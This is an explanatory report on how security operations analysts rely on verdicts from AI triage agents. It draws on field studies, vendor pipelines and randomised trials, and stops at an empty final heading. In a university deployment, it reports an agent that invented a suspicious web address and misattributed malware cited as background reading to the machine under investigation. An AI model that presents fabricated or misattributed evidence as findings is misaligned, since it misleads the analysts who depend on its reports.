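# How analysts use verdicts and evidence from AI agents in triage

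## What does the agent give the analyst, and what is the analyst asked to decide?

Alert triage means sorting incoming alerts into those that can be closed and those that need action. In computer security, this is done by a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's systems for attacks. Detection software monitors network traffic, logins and running programs, and raises an alert when something matches a rule for suspicious behaviour. Engineers write many of these rules broadly so that they miss few attacks, and as a result most alerts concern ordinary activity. Junior analysts, usually called tier 1, gather some context on each incoming alert and either close it or escalate it to more experienced colleagues.

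In a growing number of SOCs, an AI agent gathers evidence on each alert before an analyst reviews it. The agent is a language model that can call other software, such as a log search. It posts a verdict, usually benign, uncertain or malicious, along with the log entries, lookups, screenshots and reasoning behind it. The analyst then decides whether to act on the verdict. Whether the analyst follows a wrong verdict or rejects a correct one depends largely on what the agent shows and how the decision is presented in the workflow.

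SOCs want such agents mainly because they have too many alerts to investigate. Nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated, according to Microsoft's *Unify now or pay later* (2026), though Microsoft sells a remedy. Closing an alert about a real attack is a worse mistake than escalating a harmless event, because a closed alert may never get a second look and the attacker is free to continue. Escalating a harmless event wastes only some of an analyst's time, but that time adds up, and enough false alarms will eventually lead analysts to miss real attacks. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts under a steady stream of false alarms start to skim by severity score or suppress whole classes of alert.

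### Counting the mistakes

Suppose 10,000 alerts arrive and 100 of them are real attacks. An agent catches 90 of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless alerts.

| Term | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all alerts that are real threats | 100 of 10,000 (1%) |
| False negative (miss) | A real threat judged benign | 10 |
| False positive (false alarm) | A harmless event judged malicious | 99 |
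| Recall | Share of real threats caught | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Precision | Share of alerts judged malicious that really are | 90 of 189 (48%) |

This agent is right on 98.9% of the alerts, but a program that closed every alert unread would be right on 99%. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well an agent triages alerts.

Precision also depends on the base rate, which the agent doesn't control. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement at one large SOC that linked only about 0.01% of daily alerts to true attacks. At that base rate, the agent in the table would raise about 110 false alarms for every attack it caught, even with no change in its skill.

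### One alert, step by step

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called the Companion, which the researchers built at a university SOC while two of them worked shifts there as analysts. One ticket the SOC investigated concerned a connection that a sensor recorded on 6 July 2026. A machine on the network had connected to an address on Cloudflare's tunnel service, which makes a computer inside a private network reachable from outside. Attackers use such tunnels to control machines they have broken into, but the service also has many legitimate users. The SOC had to find out whether the traffic was expected.

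The Companion works through this kind of ticket in a loop, choosing each query based on the previous result. It retrieves the ticket and checks the outside address against reputation services, which keep records of known malicious sites. Next it searches the SIEM, the SOC's central store of logs, for the internal machine that made the connection around that time. The logs give only a network address, which can pass from one device to another, so the Companion looks up which device held it at that moment. It then finds the owner's name in a device register. The Companion can only read from these systems, so it cannot block traffic or close a ticket.

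The agent ends by writing a report in the SOC's own format. The report contains an assessment, a recommended action and supporting evidence, including screenshots of the pages the agent consulted. The analyst can open every query and raw result behind the report.

The analyst still has to decide whether the activity is normal for the place where it happened. On 15 tickets with this same tunnel pattern, the Companion returned "uncertain" and the analyst closed the case as benign. The analysts knew that students at the university run their own devices and that it is not unusual for a student to set up a tunnel. The Companion could not get that information from any of its tools. The analyst is also responsible for the result, since the closing report carries the analyst's name whatever the agent wrote.

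### A pipeline in which the agent closes cases

The Companion starts only when an analyst gives it a ticket. Elastic, which sells search and security software, runs agents on every alert in its own SOC and describes the workflow in *Inside Elastic InfoSec's agentic SOC*.

The workflow does much of its work before any language model runs. For alerts that involve an internet address, it runs up to 16 fixed database queries to see whether the address belongs to known company infrastructure. One query looks for a recent low-risk login from the same address. If any query finds a match, the workflow closes the alert and tags it with the reason. For the remaining alerts, it gathers the user's role, recent logins, related alerts and similar past cases from more than 20 data sources.

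An initial triage agent then reads the collected material and gives a verdict of true positive or false positive, with high or low confidence. The workflow closes high-confidence false positives automatically. Everything else becomes a case for specialist agents to investigate, each covering one area, such as Mac laptops or Amazon's cloud. The specialists are instructed to report what happened without saying whether it is malicious. A final review agent, which can read only the case and a library of published threat research, then writes the verdict, a timeline and a numbered list of recommended actions. Elastic separates the roles so that one specialist's interpretation does not influence the final verdict. The final agent can also close a case as a false positive if its confidence is high.

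A companion post, *Inside Elastic's agentic SOC*, describes a version with three agents. One looks for patterns in how analysts closed past cases from the same detection rule, another investigates, and a third summarises the result in a comment for the case file and Slack, the team's messaging app. The Slack message has a button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct". Clicking it assigns the analyst to the case, fills in the closing notes, tags the case and closes it. Elastic instructs the summarising agent to write its top line for "an analyst who has 5 seconds", with "no hedging". A confidence percentage appears just above that line.

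### What the analyst is asked

The analyst's decision differs between these systems. In the university SOC, the analyst opens, edits and files each report, so they have to decide whether the whole account of the case is right. With Elastic's button, the analyst only has to decide whether there is any reason to disagree, and clicking it leaves the same record whether they checked every log entry or read a single line.

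Other arrangements don't send every case to an analyst. Microsoft's documentation for its Security Alert Triage Agent describes a resolve-benign workflow, in which the agent closes alerts it considers false alarms without human review and leaves the ones it considers malicious open for an analyst. An analyst who works only through the open incidents can correct alerts the agent wrongly judged malicious, but won't see malicious alerts it wrongly closed.

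Misses are then found only through later audit, if at all. Microsoft's agent leaves an explanation and a diagram of its decision steps for every alert it processes, and analysts can change a classification afterwards. Elastic's automatic closures include a reason and a searchable note. These records make an audit possible, but someone still has to choose which closed cases to reopen, and nothing in the queue prompts them to do so.

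### Trust, reliance and automation bias

Researchers use "trust" to mean a person's belief about how likely the agent is to be right. Reliance is whether the person follows, checks or overrules the agent's verdict. Reliance doesn't always match trust. An analyst with 60 alerts waiting may click "correct" on a verdict they half doubt, and a careful analyst may check an agent they trust completely. Over-reliance means following the agent when it is wrong and the person could have recognized the error.

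Its opposite is disuse. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of how language models treat the output of security scanners, notes that disuse in people often results from false alarms. Something similar happened at Elastic, where analysts stopped reading the AI summaries when about 60% of verdicts were correct. Changes to the agents' context later raised that figure to 92%.

An analyst's trust is calibrated when it matches the agent's true accuracy on the kind of case at hand. An agent can be reliable on routine logins but poor on web attacks, and a single overall score doesn't show this difference.

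Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output too much weight and contrary information too little. It produces errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem that the aid did not flag. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, note that studies of aviation and monitoring tasks found both kinds of error. In triage, an analyst commits an error of commission by cutting off a student's laptop because the agent wrongly called its traffic malicious. An analyst commits an error of omission if the report covers one infected machine and the analyst never looks for a second. A wrong "benign" verdict has features of both, since it is bad advice and also a failure to raise the alarm.

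### How triage agents go wrong

Analysts can spot only some of the agent's errors by reading its report. In the university SOC, the Companion twice called a tool incorrectly, and the tool returned a visible error. On another ticket, it named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any lookup. The invented address looked like all the others, and the analyst caught it only by asking where it had come from. Banstola and colleagues also describe a ticket that cited known malware as background reading, which the Companion reported as though it were on the machine under investigation.

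The best evidence on large numbers of agent failures comes from Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a test network under attack and had agents investigate 1,247 of the resulting alerts by searching the logs. Of these alerts, 225 belonged to the attack. They compared five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Newer models have long surpassed GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, so the error rates may be out of date even where the patterns persist.

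Every approach missed at least 40% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70%. The best result came from the simplest design, which made a few searches and answered in one pass. Its published scores imply that it escalated 135 alerts and was right about 134 of them, but dismissed 91 attacks. It would have seemed almost always right to an analyst who saw only its escalations.

The investigation records point to several causes. One is that agents tended to treat an empty search as a sign that the alert was harmless, when it may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing. ReAct, a widely used design in which each search result guides the next step, dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing and 30.3% when at least one search found something. The habit usually gives the right answer because most alerts are harmless. Across the five approaches, investigations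 that found no records ended in 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed attacks.

Asking agents to review their own work made their decisions less accurate. One self-reviewing design corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132. The agents also didn't investigate more before closing an alert than before escalating it, even though a closed alert might never be looked at again. Four of the five agents had fewer records when they closed an alert than when they escalated one.

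Tsegai and colleagues then built a system, AIDA, to address these weaknesses. An agent called the Strategist requests evidence and proposes a verdict. A second agent, the Adversary, sees the verdict and the evidence but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions or gaps. A Judge weighs both agents' findings and either decides or orders another round of searching. The Judge cannot dismiss an alert only because a search found nothing.

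In one published example, the Strategist proposed, with a stated confidence of 0.95, that seven mail logins in three minutes were an attack. The Adversary objected that every login had succeeded and come from the same internal address, as happens when a mail program reconnects. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5–14.0% for the earlier designs. The challenge step explains little of this large improvement. All 31 times the Judge overturned the Strategist, it withdrew a false alarm rather than catching a missed attack. When the researchers removed roles on a smaller set of 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught 50 of the 54 attacks, as many as the full system. The extra agents reduced false alarms from five to one, but the researchers could not distinguish the Adversary's own contribution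 from chance.

The fall in misses therefore seems to come mostly from how the Strategist investigates. The researchers instructed it not to assume an alert is benign because it finds no related events, and told it that for scanning attacks the only clue may be in the alert itself. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 were for website scanning, and the researchers had adjusted the instructions using other alerts from the same recording. AIDA still caught 19 of 20 in a second recording with more varied attacks, though both recordings come from the same family of test data.

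Attacks made up 18% of the test alerts, and AIDA wrongly escalated about 1.2% of the harmless ones. In a queue where only one alert in 10,000 is an attack, the same error rate would give analysts roughly 120 false alarms for each attack caught. Analysts would have AIDA's full record of evidence, challenge and decision to help them tell attacks from false alarms, but Tsegai and colleagues did not test what analysts do with it.

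## Does seeing the agent's verdict change what analysts decide?

Seeing the agent's verdict changes what analysts decide, mostly when the agent has judged something benign. The most direct evidence is a Microsoft study, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), which randomly assigned 167 professional security analysts to sort suspicious emails with or without the company's agent. When the agent had wrongly judged a phishing email benign, 46% of the analysts who saw its verdict let the email through, compared with 17% of those who worked without the agent. Verdicts that an email was malicious had little measurable effect.

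### How the trial worked

Phishing emails impersonate a trusted sender to get the reader to open a harmful link or attachment. Staff at a large company may report hundreds or thousands of suspicious emails a week, and most are harmless. Each analyst in the trial classified 25 reported emails as malicious or not malicious. For every email, they could open a folder with a screenshot, the underlying text, a list of links, pictures of the linked pages, and attachments made safe to open. They could not change an answer once they had given it.

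The 52 analysts in the control group received the emails in random order and were not told about an AI. The 56 analysts in the "Aware" group saw the agent's verdict on the page where they answered and could read a short explanation of it in the folder. Their queue began with the five emails the agent had judged malicious. The 59 analysts in the "Blind" group received the emails in the same order as the "Aware" group but did not know that an agent had set it.

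The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders found that 11 were malicious and 82 harmless, and the agent had judged all 93 correctly. Bono therefore had to create mistakes to test the analysts. To create a miss, Bono changed the verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and attached an explanation suited to a harmless email of the same kind. For example, a message impersonating Microsoft 365 came with the explanation the agent had written for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Bono created false alarms in a similar way.

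Each queue contained one planted miss, one planted false alarm, four threats the agent had caught and 19 harmless emails it had cleared. The agent's recall and precision were therefore both 80%, close to what Microsoft measures on its own large samples. Bono told the Aware group in advance that about 80% of malicious verdicts and about 95% of benign ones were correct. Both figures were accurate for the queue, so analysts who believed them started with calibrated trust.

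Analysts scored four points for each threat they identified and one for each harmless email they cleared, to reflect the greater harm of missing a threat. Bono ranked them on combined speed and accuracy and paid them between $35 and $85.

### Where the productivity gain came from

Bono's headline result, that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many threats per minute, assumes the resolve-benign workflow, which nobody in the trial used. The Aware group went through all 25 emails, and Bono then calculated what would have happened if they had read only the flagged ones and the agent had closed the rest.

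Over the full queue, the Aware group took 50.5 minutes on average and the control group took 56.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups found about four of the five threats. So when analysts still read everything, the agent raised the number of threats found per minute by only about a tenth.

Nearly all of the remaining gain comes from emails that analysts no longer have to open. About 12% of the emails in Microsoft's sample were malicious, so an unaided analyst has to open more than eight for each threat. If the agent makes no errors, every email left in the shortened queue is a threat. Bono ran the same calculation on the Blind group, who had only the agent's ordering, to see how much the verdicts and explanations added.

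| Agent's accuracy | Share of emails that are malicious | Threats found per minute, compared with control | Share of gain from the shorter queue | Share from seeing verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 12% | 6.5 times | 83% | 17% |
| 80% precision and recall | 12% | 5.0 times | 78% | 22% |
| No errors | 20% | 4.0 times | 87% | 13% |
| 80% precision and recall | 20% | 3.1 times | 83% | 17% |

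The last row matches the queue the analysts worked through. The 6.5 figure in the top row holds only if the agent never errs. It made no errors on the 93 sampled emails, but it did on Microsoft's larger samples. Eleven threats are too few to establish perfect recall, because an agent that catches only 72% of threats would still catch all eleven about one time in 40.

The headline 77% improvement in accuracy also assumes an error-free agent. Accuracy here means the F1 score, which combines precision and recall (twice their product divided by their sum). Unaided analysts had a precision of 42% and a recall of 79%, for an average F1 of 0.53. With an error-free agent, precision under resolve-benign must be 100% because analysts never see a harmless email they could wrongly flag, and F1 rises to 0.93.

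With the more realistic 80% agent, F1 rose to 0.77, entirely because precision improved. Recall was 70% under resolve-benign and 79% for unaided analysts. Adjusting for the analysts' experience reduced that gap to four percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and Bono concludes that productivity improved without reducing protection. The trial is too small to support this conclusion. In the research question, Bono gave three points either way as an example of an acceptable change in recall, and the adjusted four-point gap exceeds that.

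### What analysts did with right and wrong verdicts

Seeing the agent's verdict affected analysts' decisions across the whole queue. The table gives the share of decisions that matched the agent's verdict. The control group never saw the verdicts, so its figures measure how often analysts reached the same answer independently.

| Email and agent's verdict | Aware group agreed | Control group gave the same answer | Difference |
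|---|---|---|---|
| Threat, correctly flagged | 88% | 82% | 6 points |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | 86% | 65% | 21 points |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 54% | 48% | 6 points |
| Threat, wrongly cleared | 46% | 17% | 29 points |

Benign verdicts moved analysts' decisions by 21 percentage points when the verdicts were right and 29 when they were wrong. Analysts became more willing to clear anything the agent had cleared. If they had combined the verdict with their own reading of the email, they should have followed correct verdicts more readily than wrong ones. The verdicts helped them avoid many false alarms, since unaided analysts wrongly flagged 35% of the harmless emails the agent cleared, but also led them to miss threats that most unaided analysts recognised.

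Each analyst saw only one planted miss, so the percentages correspond to 26 of 56 people in the Aware group and 9 of 52 in the control group. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but the true gap could be anywhere from about 12 to 46 points.

The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the verdict, because the Aware group also had the agent's explanations and a different order of emails, with every planted miss after the first five. The Blind group had that order without the verdicts, so its error rates would help separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono's table of decisions compares only the Aware and control groups.

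Bono takes the small differences on flagged emails as evidence that analysts did not rubber-stamp malicious verdicts. More than half of the analysts who saw the agent's verdict accepted the planted false alarm, but nearly half of the control group also mistook those emails for phishing, so the verdict may have had little effect. Each analyst again saw only one such email, and the result is compatible with anything from a 13-point decrease in wrong flags to a 24-point increase, so the trial could have missed a substantial amount of rubber-stamping even though it found no sign of it.

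Bono also notes that the Aware group spent longer on malicious emails, 2.8 minutes each compared with 1.9. (The published table labels these times as seconds, but they match the totals for the queue only if they are minutes.) The extra time is weak evidence of extra scrutiny, because the agent's ordering put four of the five threats among the first five emails, and people may work more slowly at the start of an unfamiliar task.

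Rejecting the agent's malicious verdicts did not clearly help the analysts. An average queue had one planted false alarm and four correct malicious verdicts. Analysts rejected the false alarm 46% of the time and the correct verdicts 12% of the time, so per queue they removed about half a false alarm but also missed about half a threat. Under the trial's scoring, they would have done better to accept every malicious verdict.

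Analysts and the agent disagreed in the same direction in the university field study, where Banstola and colleagues recorded seven outright conflicts. In all seven, the agent gave a verdict of malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as benign.

An independent experiment with people who were not professional analysts also found that they followed wrong answers. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 34 people judge emails and 24 judge network traffic, first alone and then with a chat assistant. Some of the email group did this in the reverse order. Participants accepted the assistant's suggestions more readily when the suggestions sounded definite, whether or not they were right.

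With the assistants' help, people raised fewer false alarms about emails and missed fewer intrusions in network traffic. The researchers had told the network traffic assistant to treat every event as potentially malicious until convincingly shown otherwise. This suggests that an assistant's bias toward one verdict can influence its user, although the tasks and participants also differed. The assistants ran on Llama 2 and GPT-4, both far weaker than current models, and each person judged only a few cases.

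### Why it paid to defer

The Aware group had good reason to accept benign verdicts, given what Bono had told them. A benign verdict was correct 95% of the time, so accepting one without further thought earned an average of 0.95 points. Overruling one earned four points in the 5% of cases where the email was a threat, an average of 0.20 points.

An analyst who reads the email can improve on these odds. Let *p* be the chance, after reading, that the email is a threat. Marking it malicious earns 4*p* on average and clearing it earns 1 − *p*, so overruling the agent earns more than deferring only when *p* is above 20%. Raising *p* from 5% to 20% takes fairly strong evidence, almost five times as likely to appear in a threat as in a harmless email.

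An analyst who copied all 25 verdicts without opening any emails would have scored 35 out of 40 points. Judging by the decisions in the table, the Aware group averaged about 33 and the control group about 29. Copying would also have been much faster, and speed counted towards pay. The only deterrent was a rule that cut the payment to $15 for anyone who did not complete the task in good faith.

A person whose trust in the agent matches its accuracy can still follow it into an error they would have avoided alone, so the 46% miss rate doesn't mean that analysts trusted the agent too much. Many of the additional misses were still cases of over-reliance, because the folder held enough evidence for 83% of unaided analysts to recognise the threat.

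The case for overruling a benign verdict is stronger when a missed threat does more harm. If a caught threat were worth 19 points instead of four, overruling a benign verdict without checking it would earn as much on average as accepting it, so even slight signs of a threat would justify overruling. Security staff interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) worried most about the threats that an over-trusted model might let through. An analyst who kept the habits seen in the trial would defer too often in a SOC where a miss does far more harm than four false alarms.

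### How many threats each workflow catches

Bono argues that SOCs should let the agent close the emails it judges benign. Analysts are "likely to agree with the agent anyway", Bono writes, so having them review these emails offers minimal protection. This claim can be tested against the trial's figures.

Suppose 100 threats arrive and the agent's recall is 80%. It flags 80 of them and clears 20.

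- Under resolve-benign, analysts confirm 88% of the 80 flagged threats and catch about 70. Nobody looks at the other 20.
- If the same analysts also review the cleared emails, they recognise 54% of the 20 missed threats. That adds about 11, for a total of 81.
- Analysts working without the agent catch about 82. Bono's summary of overall performance puts their recall slightly lower, at 79%.

Reviewing the benign verdicts would therefore reduce the number of missed threats from 30 to 19, a cut of more than a third. Analysts agree with the agent on most cleared emails, but most cleared emails are harmless. The benefit of review depends on the few that are threats, and analysts caught just over half of those.

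Bono's case is stronger on workload. In the trial's queue, reading the 20 cleared emails takes about 36 minutes and finds, on average, half a threat. That is more than an hour of work per threat, compared with about four and a half minutes per threat among the flagged emails. Reviewers would also raise about five false alarms for every threat they found among the cleared emails.

Recovering a missed threat takes more time and produces more false alarms as threats become rarer. If 12% of reported emails are malicious, as in Microsoft's sample, analysts would have to read about 69 cleared emails to recover one threat, which would take about two hours and produce nine false alarms. Microsoft says more than 90% of reported emails are harmless in most organisations, so these numbers would typically be higher.

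The trial's scoring slightly favours Bono's recommendation. Closing the 20 cleared emails unread earns 19 points, while the Aware group's decisions on them earned about 18.5. Leaving aside the analysts' time, reviewing them scores higher if a caught threat is worth more than about five points, or more than nine when 12% of emails are malicious. The trial did not measure how much more harm a missed phishing email does than a false alarm, which could be five times or 500 times as much, depending on the organisation.

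The agent's recall matters just as much. The next table repeats the calculation for better agents, assuming analysts still treat right and wrong verdicts as they did in the trial.

| Agent's recall | Threats caught under resolve-benign | Threats caught when aided analysts review everything | Threats caught by unaided analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 70% | 81% | 82% |
| 90% | 79% | 85% | 82% |
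| 95% | 84% | 86% | 82% |
| 99% | 87% | 88% | 82% |

Resolve-benign catches as many threats as unaided analysts once the agent's recall reaches about 93%. At 99% recall, reviewing every cleared email catches less than one more threat in 100, so Bono's description of the benefit as minimal is accurate at that level. A SOC would need to know the agent's recall on its own cases to tell which row applies.

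Hiding the verdict might make review more effective. If reviewers of cleared emails did not know the agent's verdict and performed as well as the control group, they would recognise 83% of the missed threats, bringing total recall to 87% even with the 80% agent. In the trial's queue, they would also raise about eight false alarms for each threat recovered. Bono did not test this combination.

Resolve-benign now extends beyond email to some cloud and identity alerts, for which Microsoft offers the same agent in preview. These include alerts for suspected credential theft and for accounts compromised by password guessing. The trial covered only phishing, so its figures for the agent's recall and the analysts' error rates may not carry over to these alerts.

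### How realistic were the agent's mistakes?

The estimate that review would recover 11 threats in 100 depends on the planted misses resembling real ones. The planted misses were ordinary phishing emails that the agent had in fact recognised, and unaided analysts found them no harder to spot than the other threats. An email that deceives the agent may also look more innocent to people. In that case, review would recover fewer than 11, which would support Bono's position.

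The planted explanations could bias the result the other way, because Bono checked that nothing in them obviously contradicted the email. A real agent that reaches a wrong verdict may leave clues in its reasoning, such as the invented web address that an analyst caught in the university SOC. Reviewers who read the explanation would then be more likely to notice the error than they were in the trial.

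The working conditions were also unusual. Analysts were using the agent for the first time, knew its accuracy from the start, and finished in a single session of about an hour. The trial therefore shows how people respond to a stated level of accuracy, but not how their checking changes after weeks in which nearly every verdict turns out to be right.

Microsoft sells the agent and employs Bono, which is a reason to be cautious about the choice of headline figures. But the company published the 46% miss rate, the least flattering number in the study, and readers can use the study's design to rework the results under other assumptions. Bono excluded 13 responses that scored below 40% and reports that this did not affect the qualitative findings.

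### A benchmark without known agent errors

A second randomised study found much larger improvements in accuracy. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) tested an agent made by Dropzone AI. The alliance, an industry non-profit, assigned 148 people in security operations and incident response either to use the agent or to investigate with standard tools. Everyone investigated two simulated alerts, one about access to an Amazon storage bucket and the other about a series of failed logins that suggested an attacker was trying stolen passwords.

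Investigating the storage alert took 58 minutes with the agent and 105 without it, and investigating the logins took 30 and 78 minutes, according to Dropzone AI's *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents*. The researchers counted a conclusion as accurate if the participant correctly decided whether the case needed further action. The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) reported accuracy of 97% with the agent and 68% without it on the storage alert, and 85% and 63% on the logins.

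The trade-press article *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (Virtualization Review, 2025) reports higher baselines of 86% and 81% for the participants without the agent, which would shrink the gains to 11 and four points. The lower baselines are more likely to be right because they match Dropzone's figures and the alliance's published gain of 22–29%, which is actually a difference in percentage points.

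Analysts who used the agent also did more complete work. The researchers scored each investigation against seven steps that experts considered necessary. Between the first and second alerts, completeness fell by 29% for analysts working manually and by 16% for those using the agent. The alliance attributes the decline to fatigue, but the alerts also differed, so the second may have been harder to document fully.

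These gains are far larger than those in the Microsoft trial, where correct malicious verdicts improved decisions by six points. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. An analyst can read a phishing email in two minutes, but each simulated alert took an unaided person more than an hour, so an agent that gathered the records could save much more work. Dropzone also had an interest in the outcome. It says it commissioned the study, while the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) calls it a corporate member that supported the project without influencing its content.

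The alliance's summary, press release and article on the results don't mention any wrong findings by the agent, and neither does Dropzone's account. They also don't give the agent's accuracy, so they don't establish that it was always right. The study covered only escalated alerts, in which, according to the report, people "are needed to validate a malicious finding". Participants with the agent still reached the wrong conclusion on the login alert 15% of the time. They may have followed a mistake by the agent, rejected a correct finding or misread the evidence, but the published results don't show which.

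Both groups rated their confidence between 3.6 and 3.7 on a four-point scale. These ratings can't show whether the better results came from over-reliance, though Virtualization Review takes them as a sign that they did not. An analyst who checks a correct finding thoroughly and one who accepts it unread both get the right answer, and both may feel sure of it. To tell them apart, the researchers would have had to include cases in which the agent was wrong.

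## What do analysts do with the evidence attached to a verdict?

Analysts keep most of the evidence an agent gathers but change its verdict and recommended action much more often. At the university SOC where Banstola and colleagues deployed the Companion, analysts kept text from the agent's draft in 91% of the reports they filed, its verdict in 67%, and its recommended action in 69%.

### Inside the university SOC

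The two researchers, both doctoral students, worked shifts in the SOC for 14 months. They based the Companion on what they learned, used it on their own tickets first, and offered it to other analysts for the last four months. Managers limited access to analysts they considered experienced, all of whom had at least six months in the job. Those analysts could choose whether to use the Companion and for which tickets.

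The researchers left out their own tickets and analysed 108 that six other analysts had worked between 29 April and 31 July 2026. Three of the six worked 100 of those tickets, so the results mostly describe the habits of three people. For each ticket, the researchers compared the agent's draft with the report the analyst filed and recorded which text, screenshots, verdict and recommendation the analyst had kept. Both researchers independently coded 78 of the tickets and agreed on 99% of the coding decisions for those tickets.

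They also gave each pair of texts a similarity score that ignores word order. A report that an analyst wrote from scratch still scores about 50%, because it mentions the same addresses and machines as the draft. The median score was 96.7%. Fifty-nine reports scored at least 95%, 28 scored below 75%, and only 21 fell in between. Analysts seldom edited a draft heavily. They filed 35 drafts word for word, wrote 10 reports independently and used part of the draft in the other 63. Even in that last group, the most common change was to drop the recommendation and keep nearly everything else.

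Reusing a draft saves time, though the study doesn't establish how much. The three busiest analysts had median closing times of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes, including interruptions and the time the agent took to run. No system recorded how long they took to close alerts by hand, so the estimated saving of 30–50% is based on their recollections.

*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, an earlier workshop report by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes a timed test in which the tool's builders worked eight tickets twice, once by hand and once with the agent. It reports a time saving of about 40%, but the published times give 36%. The saving was 56% when the builders worked by hand first and only 4% when they used the agent first, because a second pass over a familiar ticket is quicker. The test balanced the order, so 36% is a fair average for those eight tickets, but other analysts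 might not work as fast with a tool they hadn't built.

### Content, verdict and recommendation

Analysts reused almost as much of the agent's draft when they rejected its recommendation (median similarity 94.2%) as when they accepted it (97.2%). Their edits depended on the verdict. When they rejected the recommendation, they kept the investigation and cut the last few sentences.

| Agent's verdict | Tickets | Analyst kept the verdict | Analyst replaced the recommended action with no action |
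|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 12 | 24 |
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 10 |
| All | 108 | 72 | 34 |

Analysts closed 26 of the 40 uncertain tickets as benign and two as malicious. In 26 reports, the analyst deleted the agent's stated uncertainty and closed the ticket as benign, and these are probably the same 26 tickets. They include the 15 alerts about Cloudflare tunnels.

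Banstola and colleagues rightly attribute the tunnel closures to local knowledge that the agent lacked. Knowing that students often run tunnels makes an innocent explanation likely, but it doesn't show whether a particular tunnel belongs to a student or an intruder, so "uncertain" may have been a fair summary of the evidence about that connection. Once the analyst deletes the word, a colleague who later reads the ticket sees a benign conclusion and several screenshots, with no sign that the evidence left the question open.

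In most of the seven tickets that the agent called malicious and the analyst called benign, the two disagreed about what the evidence meant. In one, the agent made an error about malware that the ticket cited only as background reading. In five of the other six, the disagreement was over how much an address's clean reputation should count against traffic that matched an attack signature. The firewall had already blocked the traffic in four of those five. The agent treated the signature as decisive, while the analyst saw a failed attempt that needed no response. An analyst who calls such a ticket benign may still accept every fact in the agent's report.

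Analysts were less willing to use the draft when their verdict directly contradicted the agent's. The median similarity score on those seven tickets was 67.9%, compared with 97.4% when the verdicts matched. It was 96.4% when only one side was uncertain, so an uncertain agent could still save analysts most of the writing.

### Why screenshots changed adoption

The first version of the Companion reported its lookups as text, for example by writing that a reputation service had flagged an address. The text was correct, but analysts would not rely on it. One insisted on repeating every lookup by hand, which removed any benefit of using the agent. In the first four weeks, analysts used the Companion for only three of the tickets in the study.

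The first ticket with screenshots appeared on 28 May. From then on, whenever the agent looked something up, a separate program opened the corresponding page in a browser and saved a screenshot for the draft. The agent's analysis stayed the same. Analysts used the Companion on the remaining 105 tickets after this change. They kept all the screenshots in 78 of the 105 reports and some in another 17. Over the last four weeks of the usage record, they ran 48% of the SOC's tickets through the Companion.

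The screenshots helped because the agent's language model produced only text, so it could make up a sentence about a reputation score but not a picture of the service's web page. An analyst could confirm the finding at a glance. Banstola and colleagues call this verifiability, the ability to confirm a claim without redoing the work behind it, and consider it the key to adoption.

This explanation has only limited support. Median similarity rose from 50.0% to 96.7%, but the first figure comes from three tickets, and the researchers present the comparison as descriptive. Analysts were also still getting used to a new tool.

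Some of the increase has a simpler explanation. Analysts at this SOC always put screenshots in their own reports, and their reviewers expected them. Before the change, an analyst who used the Companion still had to visit each source to take the screenshots. The new feature would have saved that work even for someone who never looked closely at the images, so the number of screenshots in the final reports doesn't measure how many the analysts examined.

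Reuse also varied with layout. Drafts written under the Companion's original default instructions had a median similarity of 69.8%. The median was 94.2% under a revised version that changed only the report's layout, and 98.2% under instructions that analysts had written themselves. The groups cover different people and periods, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference. But analysts seem to have reused a draft more readily when it looked like the report they wanted to file, even though a draft's layout has no bearing on whether its conclusion is right.

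A genuine screenshot can accompany a wrong conclusion. On the ticket with the misread background material, the Companion looked up the malware on VirusTotal, a service that collects results from many antivirus programs. A screenshot of that page would have been genuine, but nothing connected the malware to the machine under investigation.

The workshop report describes a similar case, in which an alert warned of a possible SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in a web request. The agent cited the matching signature and detections on VirusTotal, judged the traffic malicious, and recommended isolating the machine and blocking the sender. The researcher then told it to look at the request, which was for an image file with "Reverse(1)" in its name. The detection rule looked for a database function called REVERSE, and the agent changed its verdict to a likely false positive. Its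 original evidence was real and easy to confirm, but the researcher needed the contents of the request to settle the question.

The Companion's two failed tool calls needed no such check, because anyone reading the record could see the errors. The web address it invented produced no error and followed the same pattern as the Cloudflare tunnel addresses the alert was about. The analyst who questioned the address could have looked for it in the raw tool results, but nothing in the draft prompted anyone to do so.

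### When explanations help and when they only persuade

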